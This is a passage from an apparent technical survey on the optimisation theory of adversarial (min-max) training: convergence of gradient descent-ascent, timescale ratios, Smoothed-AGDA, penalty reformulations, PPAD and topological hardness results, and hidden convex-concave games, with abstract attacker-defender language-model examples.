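f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4.

The attacker's best response to x is y = 4x, which gives Φ(x) = 7x²/2, so the defender's most robust choice is x = 0. The origin is a local minimax point, because f_yy = −½ and f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx = −1 + 8 = 7. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because f_xx = −1, so the defender could lower its loss by moving in either direction if the attacker stayed at y = 0.

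With timescale ratio τ, the gradient flow is

dx/dt = x − 2y, dy/dt = τ(2x − y/2).

A linear flow in two variables converges exactly when its matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is 1 − τ/2 and the determinant is 7τ/2. The players therefore spiral outward for τ < 2, circle the origin at τ = 2 and converge to it for τ > 2. Above τ ≈ 60 they converge without rotating. As τ grows further, one eigenvalue approaches −7, the rate of gradient descent on Φ. The other grows like −τ/2, the rate at which the attacker approaches its best response.

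With finite steps, a high ratio τ requires the defender to take small steps, because the attacker overshoots its own best response if its step exceeds 4. When τ is large, the defender's step must therefore stay below about 4/τ. The defender's largest stable step is 0.11 at τ = 10, peaks just under 0.14 near τ = 60 and falls to 0.004 at τ = 1,000.

### Which points survive a fast attacker

The same test explains what happens near any stationary point when each player controls one number. Write a = f_xx, b = f_xy and d = −f_yy. The point is stable if

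a + τd > 0 and ad + b² > 0.

If d > 0, the attacker is at a local maximum. Dividing the second inequality by d gives a + b²/d > 0, the second-derivative test for a local minimax point, and the first inequality holds when τ > −a/d. If d < 0, the attacker is at a local minimum, and the first inequality fails for large τ. For example, in the game x²/2 + 2xy + y²/4, the players move away from the origin when τ > 2 but converge to it when τ < 2, even though y = 0 is the weakest attack against x = 0.

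*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) extended this to any number of parameters. It proved that a stationary point is stable for every τ above some finite threshold if and only if it passes the second-derivative test for a local minimax point. Every other point that is stable at equal speeds becomes unstable when τ exceeds a finite threshold that depends on the point. The theorem requires both f_yy and f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx to be invertible. The two-weight network doesn't meet this requirement because its solutions form a surface.

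Fiez and Ratliff also give a formula for the threshold, but it uses the second derivatives at the solution, which a developer doesn't have before training. In their experiments with GANs on the CIFAR-10 and CelebA image datasets, the ratio strongly affected performance, and its effect depended on how heavily they regularised the discriminator.

The threshold is bounded if f is strongly concave in y, meaning that f curves downward by at least μ in every direction open to the attacker. When each player controls one number, −a is at most ℓ and d is at least μ, so the threshold −a/d is at most κ = ℓ/μ. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) proves that κ is also the exact worst-case threshold for local convergence when there are more parameters. At a ratio of 2κ, GDA needs nearly as few gradients as gradient descent applied directly to Φ. The example above has ℓ = 2 and μ = ½, so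 κ = 4, and its threshold of 2 is within the bound.

### Why global guarantees use a ratio of order κ²

Those results apply only near a solution. Guarantees from any starting point exist for games in which the attacker's problem satisfies the PL condition and the defender's may be arbitrarily non-convex. They rely on bounding the error in the defender's gradient. Under the PL condition, the distance from y to the nearest best attack is at most ‖∇_y f‖/μ, where ∇_y f is the attacker's gradient. By smoothness,

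‖∇_x f(x, y) − ∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ κ‖∇_y f(x, y)‖.

The defender's direction is therefore reliable when the attacker's gradient is small. To show that both players make progress together, Ha tracks the quantity

V = Φ(x) + ⅛[Φ(x) − f(x, y)],

which combines the worst-case loss with the attacker's remaining gap. Let η be the defender's step size. Ignoring terms of order η² and noise, one step of GDA lowers V by at least

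(9η/16)‖∇Φ‖² + η(τ/8 − 9κ²/16)‖∇_y f‖².

The factor κ² appears because the error bound is squared. If τ is at least 4.5κ², the attacker closes its gap fast enough to offset the defender's misdirected steps. Ha uses 16κ² to cover the neglected terms as well.

The step sizes determine the number of steps. The attacker's step size can be at most of order 1/ℓ, so the defender's is of order 1/(κ²ℓ). If Δ is the initial value of Φ minus its lowest possible value, GDA reduces the gradient of Φ to size ε in about κ²ℓΔ/ε² steps. Gradient noise with variance σ² adds about κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴ steps, because its contribution to V is proportional to the square of the attacker's step size, and the attacker's step size is of order κ² times the defender's.

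*Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues) uses a similar quantity to prove a stronger result than a small gradient. With τ ≥ 7κ² and exact gradients, GDA converges to a strict local minimax point from almost every start, provided that every unstable stationary point has a direction of escape and no purely rotational directions. For the example above, this condition requires τ ≥ 112, although any τ above 2 works.

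Their proof assumes that the PL condition makes f_yy invertible at every stationary point. This is true if the best attack is isolated, but not in general. For an attacker with two parameters, −y₁² satisfies the PL condition but has no curvature in y₂. Since networks usually have many equivalent solutions, the stronger conclusion may not apply to them.

### Ha's lower bounds for GDA

In October 2026, Ha showed that tuning the ratio and step sizes cannot improve these step counts by more than a constant factor. The result covers simultaneous and alternating GDA with one noisy gradient per player per step. The developer may choose any fixed ratio τ ≥ 1 and any sequence of step sizes that never increases, and may use ℓ, κ, Δ, σ and the number of steps T to choose them. Ha then constructs a game that is hard for that choice. For small ε and large enough κ, the number of steps needed in the worst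 case is of order

κ²ℓΔ/ε² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴,

where ε² bounds the average squared gradient of Φ over the run.

The proof treats low and high ratios separately. For ratios below a small multiple of κ², Ha builds a game with an attracting cycle. The defender controls a vector u in the plane, and the attacker controls two such vectors, a and b:

f = √2 u·a − ‖a‖² − ½‖R(a, b)‖².

The term √2 u·a makes the players rotate, and −‖a‖² damps the rotation. The function R acts through b to cancel the damping along one circular orbit and to pull nearby runs towards it. For every a there is some b with R = 0, so R doesn't change the worst-case loss, which is Φ(u) = ½‖u‖². The defender therefore keeps circling at a distance of 1 from the minimum of Φ, even though plain gradient descent on Φ would go straight to it.

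This cycle occurs at equal speeds, as in Mourrat's counterexample. Ha extends it to other ratios by changing the units of x and y. If one unit of y becomes √τ times as long as one unit of x, GDA with ratio τ follows the same path as equal-speed GDA in the original game. The change of units also raises the condition number to a multiple of √τ, so the game has condition number at most κ when τ is below a multiple of κ². With an extra attacker variable, even a schedule that opens with very long steps lands on the cycle. Throughout the run, the squared gradient of Φ stays above a fixed fraction of ℓΔ, even without noise.

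High ratios avoid this trap but are slow and sensitive to noise. One hard game contains a long, gentle slope, which Ha calls a corridor. Let S be the sum of the attacker's step sizes. The defender's step sizes add up to only S/τ, so a slope whose squared gradient is about τΔ/S is long enough to keep the defender on it for the whole run. Attacker step sizes much larger than 1/ℓ would increase S, but they are unstable on another game in the proof. Doubling τ therefore doubles the worst-case number of steps.

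The same game also has a noisy part. A single error of size δ in one of the attacker's variables makes another variable respond before a third can compensate, which pushes the defender off course by about κδ/τ. Measured in the attacker's accumulated step size, this displacement takes about κ/ℓ to build up and τ/(κℓ) to disappear, so it decays over a period τ/κ² times as long as the buildup. The resulting average squared gradient is about κ⁴ℓσ²S/(τT). A larger S shortens the time on the slope but increases this noise error, and a larger τ does the opposite. The product of the slope and noise errors is κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T for any S and τ, so at least one error is as large as the square root of that product.

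These are worst cases, and a low ratio may work well in a particular game, as the quadratic example shows. Ha also points out that the theorem does not address schedules whose steps sometimes grow or become negative. It does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam either.

### Smoothed-AGDA

Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, analysed a method that avoids the high ratio. Smoothed-AGDA is alternating GDA with a third variable c, a moving centre that holds the defender back:

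x ← x − η₁[∇_x f(x, y) + 2ℓ(x − c)],

y ← y + η₂∇_y f(x, y),

c ← c + β(x − c).

For a fixed centre c, the players face the game f(x, y) + ℓ‖x − c‖², which is strongly convex for the defender. They can solve it at similar speeds, and the centre then moves slowly towards the solution, with β proportional to 1/κ. In Yang and colleagues' proof for exact gradients, the attacker's step is actually 48 times shorter than the defender's.

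With exact gradients, Smoothed-AGDA needs about κℓΔ/ε² steps, and noise adds about κ²ℓΔσ²/ε⁴. For κ = 100, the factors that depend on κ are:

| Method | Exact gradients | Noise term |
|---|---|---|
| GDA with the best fixed ratio | κ² = 10,000 | κ⁴ = 100,000,000 |
| Smoothed-AGDA | κ = 100 | κ² = 10,000 |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a worst-case job that takes Smoothed-AGDA an hour would take GDA about four days with exact gradients and nearly 14 months when noise dominates. With noisy gradients, turning the output into a point where Φ itself is nearly stationary takes about κ⁵σ²/ε² more samples, which is negligible only if ε is small.

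According to *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization*, no method that uses only exact gradients can improve on the factor of κ. The paper's proof has been formalised in the proof checker Lean. When the gradients are noisy, methods with momentum reduce ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³, but Ha notes that they need stronger assumptions about the gradient samples and have worse factors of κ.

Yang and colleagues' experiments are small but agree with the theory. On a regression problem in which the attacker alters the target values, Smoothed-AGDA converged much faster than alternating GDA at the same step sizes. On a GAN with a five-neuron generator, Smoothed-AGDA beat alternating GDA and Adam, but RMSprop, another optimiser with adaptive step sizes, did slightly better.

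### The assumption that a language-model attacker breaks

All these guarantees assume that the attacker has a best attack at some finite parameter setting and satisfies the PL condition. A language-model attacker can violate both assumptions, as the earlier example with two prompts shows. Let θ be the attacker's only parameter and q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) the probability that it sends p₀, the prompt on which the defender always fails, so that f = q. As θ grows, q approaches 1 but does not reach it at any finite θ, so there is no best attack.

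The PL condition requires ½q²(1 − q)² ≥ μ(1 − q), or

μ ≤ ½q²(1 − q).

No positive μ satisfies this for every q. If training starts at q = 10⁻⁶, μ can be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³. Since ℓ is about 0.1 here, κ is about 2 × 10¹¹, and the defender would barely move with a ratio of order κ².

A KL penalty gives the attacker a finite optimum but doesn't restore the PL condition, because the gradients of both the reward and the penalty vanish as q approaches 0. Penalising θ² would restore both assumptions in this example, though μ could still be tiny. A real attacker may also have local maxima, and rescaling rewards or clipping updates biases its gradient estimates, which Ha's assumptions exclude.

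Restricting the attacker is another option. For classifiers, Fiez and colleagues describe a version of the game where one attack is precomputed for each wrong label and the attacker chooses only how to weight them. A suitable penalty on the weights makes the attacker's problem strongly concave, but the guarantee then covers only mixtures of these precomputed attacks.

### Turning the game into a single minimisation

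Dong and colleagues replaced the race between the players with one function that both sets of parameters minimise. Their September 2026 method doesn't need the attacker's stationary points to be maxima. It starts from the attacker's proximal response,

w(x, y) = the v that maximises f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖²,

which is the best attack near y when moving away from y has a price. If p exceeds the smoothness constant of f, this problem is strongly concave and has a unique solution, however irregular f itself is. The stationarity gap is the attacker's net gain from this move:

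G(x, y) = f(x, w) − (p/2)‖w − y‖² − f(x, y).

G is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the attacker's gradient is zero. The penalty function is

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + λG(x, y),

with a fixed weight λ. Its gradient requires no second derivatives of f:

∇P(x, y) = ∇f(x, y) + λ[∇f(x, w) − ∇f(x, y)].

A stationary point of P could in principle be a place where the two terms cancel without solving the game. To exclude this, Dong and colleagues assume a form of local regularity. Let D = ∇_y f(x, w) − ∇_y f(x, y) be the change in the attacker's gradient between y and w. Wherever that gradient is small at both points and w is close to y, they require

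‖w − y‖ ≤ s‖D‖

for some constant s. The definition of w implies ∇_y f(x, w) = p(w − y). Substituting this into the attacker's part of ∇P = 0 gives

p(w − y) + (λ − 1)D = 0.

Hence (λ − 1)‖D‖ = p‖w − y‖ ≤ ps‖D‖. If λ > 1 + ps, then D = 0. It follows that w = y, the attacker's gradient is zero, and the defender's part of ∇P reduces to ∇_x f, which must be zero too, so the point is game-stationary. A large λ also keeps G small throughout the region where P stays below its starting bound, so the run remains where the regularity assumption applies.

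The quadratic game from the start of this section shows the effect. For p = 3/2, the regularity constant is s = 2, so λ must exceed 4. With λ = 8,

P(x, y) = 7.5x² − 2xy + y²/4,

a convex bowl whose only minimum is the origin. Gradient descent reaches it without any timescale separation. (Here p only needs to exceed the attacker's own curvature, which is ½.)

Finding a point where the gradient of P has norm at most ε takes order ε⁻² steps, as is usual for minimisation. P is smooth in the relevant region, so each gradient step lowers it by at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇P‖². Since P is also bounded below there, after N steps the smallest squared gradient norm among the iterates, though not necessarily that of the last one, is at most of order 1/N. Each step also needs about log(1/ε) gradient evaluations to compute w accurately enough, because the maximisation over w is strongly concave.

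### Weak attacks and excluded games

The method lowers P in y as well as in x, so it does not favor strong attacks. At any point where the attacker's gradient is zero, P equals f, so a weaker attack gives a lower P. In Dong and colleagues' own example, a defender predicts a number x and an attacker chooses the label u between −5 and 5. At one game-stationary point, the attack gives a loss of 0, although the worst label would give 12.5. P also has a local minimum near x = y = 0.9, where the attacker's label equals the prediction and the squared-error loss is therefore zero. The label −5 would raise that loss to about 17.

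The numerical experiments have a similar difficulty, because in both test games the attacker can raise the loss without limit, so Φ is infinite for every x and no robust defender exists. On a three-variable quadratic game, the method reached a gradient of 10⁻⁶ after 1,120 steps and 14,586 gradient evaluations, while GDA diverged at ratios of 0.1, 1 and 20. A 30-variable version gave the same pattern. The experiments show that the method can find stationary points that GDA moves away from, including points where the attacker could still raise the loss.

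The regularity assumption excludes attackers whose stationary points are too flat. For example, if f behaves like −y⁴ near y = 0, s would have to be at least about 1/(12y²), which grows without bound as y approaches 0. The assumption holds if f_yy has no zero eigenvalue at any point where the attacker's gradient is zero, whether that point is a maximum, a minimum or a saddle. Dong and colleagues give a version for attacks with a budget, but it assumes a single, strongly convex constraint. A bound on the total squared change to an image meets this condition, but the separate bound on each pixel from the first section does not.

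The compactness assumption requires the set where P stays below its starting bound to fit inside the same bounded region for all large λ. The two-prompt attacker violates this assumption because f and G both stay bounded as θ goes to minus infinity. The game −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y², on which extragradient converged in the previous section, also violates it, because along the line y = −10x the attacker's gradient is zero and P = −5.05x², which has no lower bound.

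Because of these exclusions, a step count of order ε⁻² does not contradict the general hardness of finding stationary points in games. The count omits factors that depend on s, λ and the size of the bounded region. Any family of games that no efficient method can solve must therefore violate one of the assumptions or make these factors grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the game.

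## What no efficient or continuous algorithm can do

Dong and colleagues had to exclude some games, because no efficient method can find a stationary point in every smooth game. Researchers proved this in 2026 for the kind of game that matters in adversarial training, where neither player's choice restricts what the other may choose. A separate result from topology, about continuous training rules, excludes much less but holds however much computing power is available.

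### A search that always has an answer

Suppose each player picks d numbers between 0 and 1. A pair (x, y) is ε-stationary if neither player can gain more than ε, to first order, by moving anywhere in its box:

⟨gradient of f in x, x′ − x⟩ ≥ −ε and ⟨gradient of f in y, y′ − y⟩ ≤ ε for all allowed x′ and y′.

Such a pair always exists because a GDA step followed by projection maps the box continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. The theorem does not give a quick way to find such a point.

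Complexity theorists use a class called PPAD here, because NP-hardness is unsuited to problems that always have a solution. They define PPAD through a problem called End-of-the-Line. In this problem, arrows join 2^N nodes, with at most one arrow into each node and one out of it, and a short program computes any node's neighbours. One known node has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find another node where a line starts or stops. Such a node must exist, since a line that starts in a finite graph has to stop somewhere. But following the line could take about 2^N steps, or 10³⁰ for N = 100, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

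A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for End-of-the-Line. A PPAD-hard problem is PPAD-complete if it can also be rewritten as End-of-the-Line. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game with finitely many actions.

Minimising a single function is easier, since gradient descent reaches an ε-stationary point in about 1/ε² steps. The problem becomes hard only when ε must be exponentially small. It then belongs to CLS, the part of PPAD where some measure of progress improves at every step, whereas GDA has no such measure in general.

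### From joint constraints to independent ones

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete when the players share a joint constraint, so that the defender's choice limits the attacker's. A simple game shows how much work the constraint does. Let V be a vector field on the box, and let

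f(x, y) = ⟨V(x), x − y⟩, where x and y must stay very close together.

The attacker's gradient is −V(x). The defender's gradient is V(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which the constraint makes negligible. The attacker ascends its gradient and the defender descends its own, so both move along −V and can stop only at a solution of the variational inequality for V. Finding such a solution is PPAD-hard even when V is linear.

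However, f is linear in y, so without the joint constraint the game would be non-convex for the defender but concave for the attacker, and algorithms can solve such games in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that even bilinear games are PPAD-hard when the two players face different coupled constraints. With independent constraints, bilinear games are convex-concave and easy to solve. A classifier's weights don't restrict which perturbations an attacker may use, so these results left adversarial training open.

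According to Soleymani and colleagues, Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan proved in 2025 that finding a symmetric equilibrium, where both players make the same choice, is PPAD-complete for symmetric quadratic games. The result covered only symmetric equilibria, so it left open whether asymmetric ones were easier to find.

In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed both restrictions by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard when each player ranges freely over its own box, even if 1/ε and the smoothness constant grow only polynomially with d. So unless PPAD = P, no algorithm can find ε-stationary points of every smooth game in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

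### How a zero-sum game can encode a hard puzzle

Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria often relied on one player imitating the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because a reward for staying close to the opponent is a reward for the opponent to get away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead use the distance between the players to carry information:

1. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete puzzle in which logic gates feed into one another in loops and the solver must find values that satisfy every gate. Each node of the circuit gets a block of the defender's numbers and a block of the attacker's. The node has the value 1 if the blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close.
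2. Each gate's output switches a small game on or off at the next node. If the output is 0, the small game is off and the blocks end up together. If it is 1, the small game should drive them apart.
3. The blocks at a node also affect gates further along, which disturbs both players' gradients. To cancel this disturbance, the construction contains n copies of each block, and copy i has an extra term Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² with its own weight Mᵢ. Where the weight is far from cancelling the disturbance, one player chases and the other flees in the same direction, so they end up close together, for example against the same wall of the box. These copies add so little distance that the disturbance grows only like log n. The weights cover a range that grows like n, so some of them must nearly cancel it.
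4. In those copies, the small game decides what happens. No small game of this kind can always drive the players apart, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees a stationary point where they coincide. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore use ⟨V(x), x − y⟩ with a linear V. If the players stay together when they should be apart, they have solved the variational inequality for V, which is itself PPAD-hard.

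Every stationary point of the whole game thus solves either the circuit or the variational inequality, and a solution to either one solves End-of-the-Line.

This argument gives the algorithm a full description of f, but training usually only evaluates f and its gradient at chosen points. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) covers that setting by adding a gate to the circuit. An algorithm can learn the gate's rule only by querying it. The paper proves that the number of evaluations must grow exponentially in some power of d, even when ε shrinks only polynomially. The result doesn't depend on PPAD ≠ P, and it holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between evaluations.

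### Quadratic games and games with two numbers

The problem remains PPAD-hard for functions simpler than the elaborate ones in those proofs. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves this for quadratics in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. The proof starts with a hard cubic game and replaces each cubic term with quadratic terms in extra variables. The result again holds for accuracy polynomial in 1/d.

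The gradient field of a quadratic game is linear apart from a constant, so without constraints, finding a stationary point would only require solving a system of linear equations. In a box, each of the 2d numbers can be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives 3^(2d) combinations. The difficulty is in finding the right combination, because once it is known, a linear system gives the rest.

In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) independently proved the quadratic result and extended it to small teams. The members of a team share one loss but randomise separately, as two independently trained attackers might against two independently trained classifiers. A game of one player against one can be solved exactly in polynomial time. Games of several players against one are CLS-complete, though the hardness is proved only for exponentially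 small ε. Games of two against two are PPAD-complete even when ε is only polynomially small, which makes them as hard as general-sum games. How hard team games are when ε stays fixed as the game grows remains open.

At the other extreme, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (October 2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied games in which each player controls a single number. A fine grid search solves these games with about 1/ε² evaluations. The open question was whether some method needs only a number polynomial in log(1/ε), which is roughly the number of correct digits. They proved that every deterministic method needs at least order 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case, so two more correct digits can multiply the number of evaluations needed by ten. They also proved that the problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm sees a full description of f.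 The problem lies in PPAD, so its exact difficulty is somewhere between CLS and PPAD.

| Problem | What the proof rules out | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with joint constraints | time polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD ≠ P | Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis |
| Game with independent constraints | time polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD ≠ P | Bernasconi and Castiglioni |
| The same, using only values and gradients of f | a number of evaluations polynomial in d and 1/ε | none | Bernasconi and colleagues |
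| Quadratic game with independent constraints | time polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD ≠ P | Bernasconi and colleagues; Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Game with one number per player | time polynomial in log(1/ε) | CLS not contained in P | Kalavasis and colleagues |

### Why a continuous rule cannot reach a whole loop

In November 2026, Soleymani and colleagues asked whether a training rule could lead every starting point to the set of equilibria, however long the rule takes to compute. The equilibria here are the game-stationary points of a constrained game. The rule must be deterministic and continuous, so that nearby points stay close after one step, and it must leave every equilibrium where it is. They also require uniform attraction, meaning that for any neighbourhood of the equilibrium set, there is a number of steps N after which the points reached from every start are inside it.

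They proved that no such rule exists if the equilibrium set contains a loop around a hole. For example, suppose the players' possible choices form a disc and the equilibria form its boundary circle. If the rule attracts uniformly, then after N steps it has carried the whole disc into a thin ring next to the boundary. The concentric circles in the disc shrink continuously from the boundary to the centre, and these N steps carry each of them to a closed curve in the ring. The boundary circle stays in place, so its curve goes once around the ring, while the centre goes to a single point. The curves would therefore shrink a loop around the ring to a point without leaving the ring, which is impossible because the loop would have to cross the hole.

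The general proof replaces the picture with cohomology, an algebraic way of detecting holes of every dimension. A box has no holes, so any loop inside it can be contracted to a point. A continuous rule would map this contraction into the neighbourhood of the equilibria, where the loop can't be contracted.

One consequence is a limit on how convergence can be proved. Many proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the players reach a solution. For these equilibrium sets, no continuous rule that leaves every equilibrium unchanged can have a continuous Lyapunov function that is zero exactly on the set and falls everywhere else.

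### A loop of equilibria in a quadratic game

Soleymani and colleagues' example gives each player three numbers between 0 and 1. With the defender as the minimiser, it is

f(x, y) = x₂ − x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − ½‖x − y‖².

The attacker does best by copying the defender, so y = x at every equilibrium. The worst-case loss is what remains, and it can also be written as

Φ(x) = (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃) + x₁(1 − x₂)x₃.

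The equilibria are the centre of the defender's cube, (½, ½, ½), and all the points on a closed path along six of the cube's edges. The path passes through the corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1), in that order, and returns to the start. On its first edge, x = (t, 0, 0), the gradient of Φ is (0, 1 − t, t), so the defender could lower its loss only by reducing x₂ or x₃, which are already zero.

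By the second formula, Φ is zero on the loop and positive everywhere else, so every point on the loop is a global minimax point. The centre, where Φ is ¼, is a saddle point of Φ. Gradient descent on Φ with small steps approaches the loop from all starting points except those on the line from (0,1,0) to (1,0,1), which lead to the centre. From starting points near that line, it can take arbitrarily long to move away from the centre, so the attraction isn't uniform. The game is also computationally easy, since f is strongly concave in y.

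The isolated centre is enough to rule out uniform attraction to the full set. The box is in one piece, and a continuous rule keeps it in one piece, so the rule can't carry the box into two separate neighbourhoods while leaving a point fixed in each. The same obstacle arises for a single learner that minimises −(x − ½)² with x between 0 and 1, where 0, ½ and 1 are all stationary. The loop is a separate obstacle, because even if the centre is dropped from the target, no continuous rule that fixes every point of the loop can carry the whole box close to it.

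Unlike the computational results, the topological barrier therefore doesn't separate games from minimisation. Soleymani and colleagues note that it applies to projected gradient descent on a three-variable quadratic.

The barrier also holds under small changes to the game, so it applies to a positive-volume set of quadratic games. It extends to sets of approximate equilibria, but only for rules that stop at every approximate equilibrium, which ordinary gradient steps do not do.

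### Which methods the barrier covers

The theorem covers continuous gradient flow and projected GDA, including GDA with step sizes that change over time. It also covers extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods if their memory of past gradients lies in a bounded region without holes and every equilibrium, paired with one fixed memory state, is a fixed point of the method. Such memory doesn't help, because the target in the larger space has the same holes.

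Several kinds of method escape:

- Randomised methods, including those with noisy gradients, because the same point can move to different places.
- Discontinuous methods, such as those that switch rules at a threshold, because they can tear the box apart.
- Methods that converge to one selected equilibrium, because they don't have to leave the others fixed.
- Methods that keep moving along the equilibrium set.

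Training with sampled batches or text is randomised. A developer also needs only one good defender, rather than a rule under which every equilibrium is a fixed point. For practical training, the barrier matters mainly for choosing what kind of convergence proof to attempt.

### Players who see only their own losses

A third limit applies to uncoupled dynamics, in which each player knows its own loss function and the history of play, but not the other player's loss function. Soleymani and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no such dynamics can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in all games, even when the equilibrium is unique. Later work examined how randomness and longer memory change what uncoupled players can achieve.

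This restriction rules nothing out in a purely zero-sum game, because a player that knows its own loss also knows its opponent's. It matters in general-sum games, such as those with added rewards for helpfulness and coherent prompts. In such games, training is uncoupled if each model updates only from its own reward. Consensus optimisation is coupled, because each player also responds to the length of the other's gradient.

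### What worst-case results imply for trained networks

The computational results show that any guarantee of efficiently finding stationary points must assume more than smoothness and bounded parameters. The same applies to guarantees of efficiently finding local Nash equilibria or local minimax points whenever a stationary point exists, since both are stationary points. This limit holds for any optimiser, so improving extragradient or Adam can't remove it.

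Efficient algorithms can succeed when the game has extra structure. For example, if the attacker's problem satisfies the PL condition, GDA finds nearly stationary points of Φ with the polynomial complexity that Ha analysed. Networks may have other helpful structure, such as a game that is simple in terms of their outputs even though it is complicated in terms of their parameters.

The proofs also have little bearing on games of realistic size. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction uses at least 2⁶⁴ copies of each block, so each player has more than 10¹⁹ parameters, and it sets ε below 10⁻⁴². Developers don't train networks of that size or to that accuracy. A tighter proof could narrow the gap, but the current construction can't explain why a particular training run cycles. The cycling may have a much simpler cause, like the rotation in f = xy.

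Finally, the hardness concerns reaching a stationary point. The examples in earlier sections showed that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defender, so a run that never converges can still produce a good defender at some step.

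## Games that are simple in behaviour but not in parameters

The hardness results concern games with no structure beyond smoothness, but many games between neural networks are simple in terms of what the networks do. In the one-turn language-model game, let a(p) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt p, and d(r|p) the probability that the defender answers it with r. The average harm is

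f = Σ a(p) d(r|p) h(p, r), summed over all prompts and answers.

With either player fixed, f is linear in the other player's probabilities, so the game is bilinear at the level of behaviour.

Image classifiers have a similar structure if the attacker randomises. The two-weight network's loss is ½(w(1 + y) − 1)², where w is the product of its weights. This loss is convex in w, and its average over random perturbations y is linear in the attacker's probabilities. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give w = 1, so the sign symmetry that broke monotonicity disappears. However, the attacker in standard adversarial training updates a single perturbation by gradient steps, so it doesn't play this version of the game.

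### Hidden convex-concave games

A hidden convex-concave game has the form

f(x, y) = g(u(x), v(y)),

where u and v are the players' outputs and g is convex in u and concave in v. An equilibrium of g is a more meaningful target than a local equilibrium in the weights, because neither player could gain from any change in its outputs, however large.

The earlier game between role-play and disguised spelling has this form, with g(u, v) = ½ − 2(u − ½)(v − ½), and is a version of the classic game of matching pennies. Let sigmoids produce the probabilities of guarding against role-play, u = σ(x), and of sending it, v = σ(y), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In terms of u and v, the field is monotone, because g has no curvature of its own in either variable. In terms of x and y, the diagonal entries of the symmetric part S are

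f_xx = 4u(1 − u)(u − ½)(v − ½) and −f_yy = −4v(1 − v)(u − ½)(v − ½).

These have opposite signs unless u or v equals ½. One of them is therefore negative at almost every point, and monotonicity fails.

GDA can still succeed, as Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021), proved for the continuous-time flow. They assume that each output has its own separate set of parameters. Under the flow, an output u then changes at the rate −‖∇u‖² ∂g/∂u, so its speed depends on how sensitive it is to its parameters. To cancel this factor, the proof reuses the quantity H that stays constant in hidden bilinear games, now measured from a hidden equilibrium (u\*, v\*) instead of from ½. Along the flow,

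dH/dt = −(u − u\*) ∂g/∂u + (v − v\*) ∂g/∂v ≤ 0.

The inequality follows from the monotonicity of the hidden game, so the game doesn't need to be monotone in the weights. In matching pennies, H = cosh x + cosh y − 2 and dH/dt = 0, so the players cycle. If g is strictly convex in u or strictly concave in v, the outputs converge to a hidden equilibrium.

The starting point also has to be "safe", meaning that no output starts at a stationary point of its own function and each can reach its equilibrium value along its gradient path. The paper gives a biological example in which a trait appears when exactly one of two genes is active. If both genes start with the same probability s of being active, their probabilities remain equal, and the trait appears with probability 2s(1 − s). This never exceeds ½, so it cannot reach an equilibrium at 0.6. Under mild conditions on u and v, almost all starting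 points are safe.

Adding the penalty (λ/2)(u² − v²) to matching pennies supplies the missing curvature, so the outputs converge exponentially at a rate proportional to λ. The penalty also moves the equilibrium, from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.474, 0.524) at λ = 0.1.

### Training towards target outputs

Large networks don't have separate parameters for each output. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, avoid this restriction by choosing the next step in the space of outputs and then training the networks to follow it. Let w(z) be the two players' joint outputs and G the gradient field of the hidden game. Each round sets the target w(z(t)) − ηG(w(z(t))) and lowers the surrogate loss

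½‖w(z) − target‖²

with an ordinary optimiser such as Adam.

The optimiser has to come close enough to the target but need not reach it. Let μ be the strong-monotonicity constant of G and L its Lipschitz constant, and suppose each round leaves at most a fraction α² of the surrogate loss that the networks could remove. If α < μ/L and η is small enough, the outputs converge linearly. The theorem also requires the set of possible outputs to be convex, with a solution in its interior.

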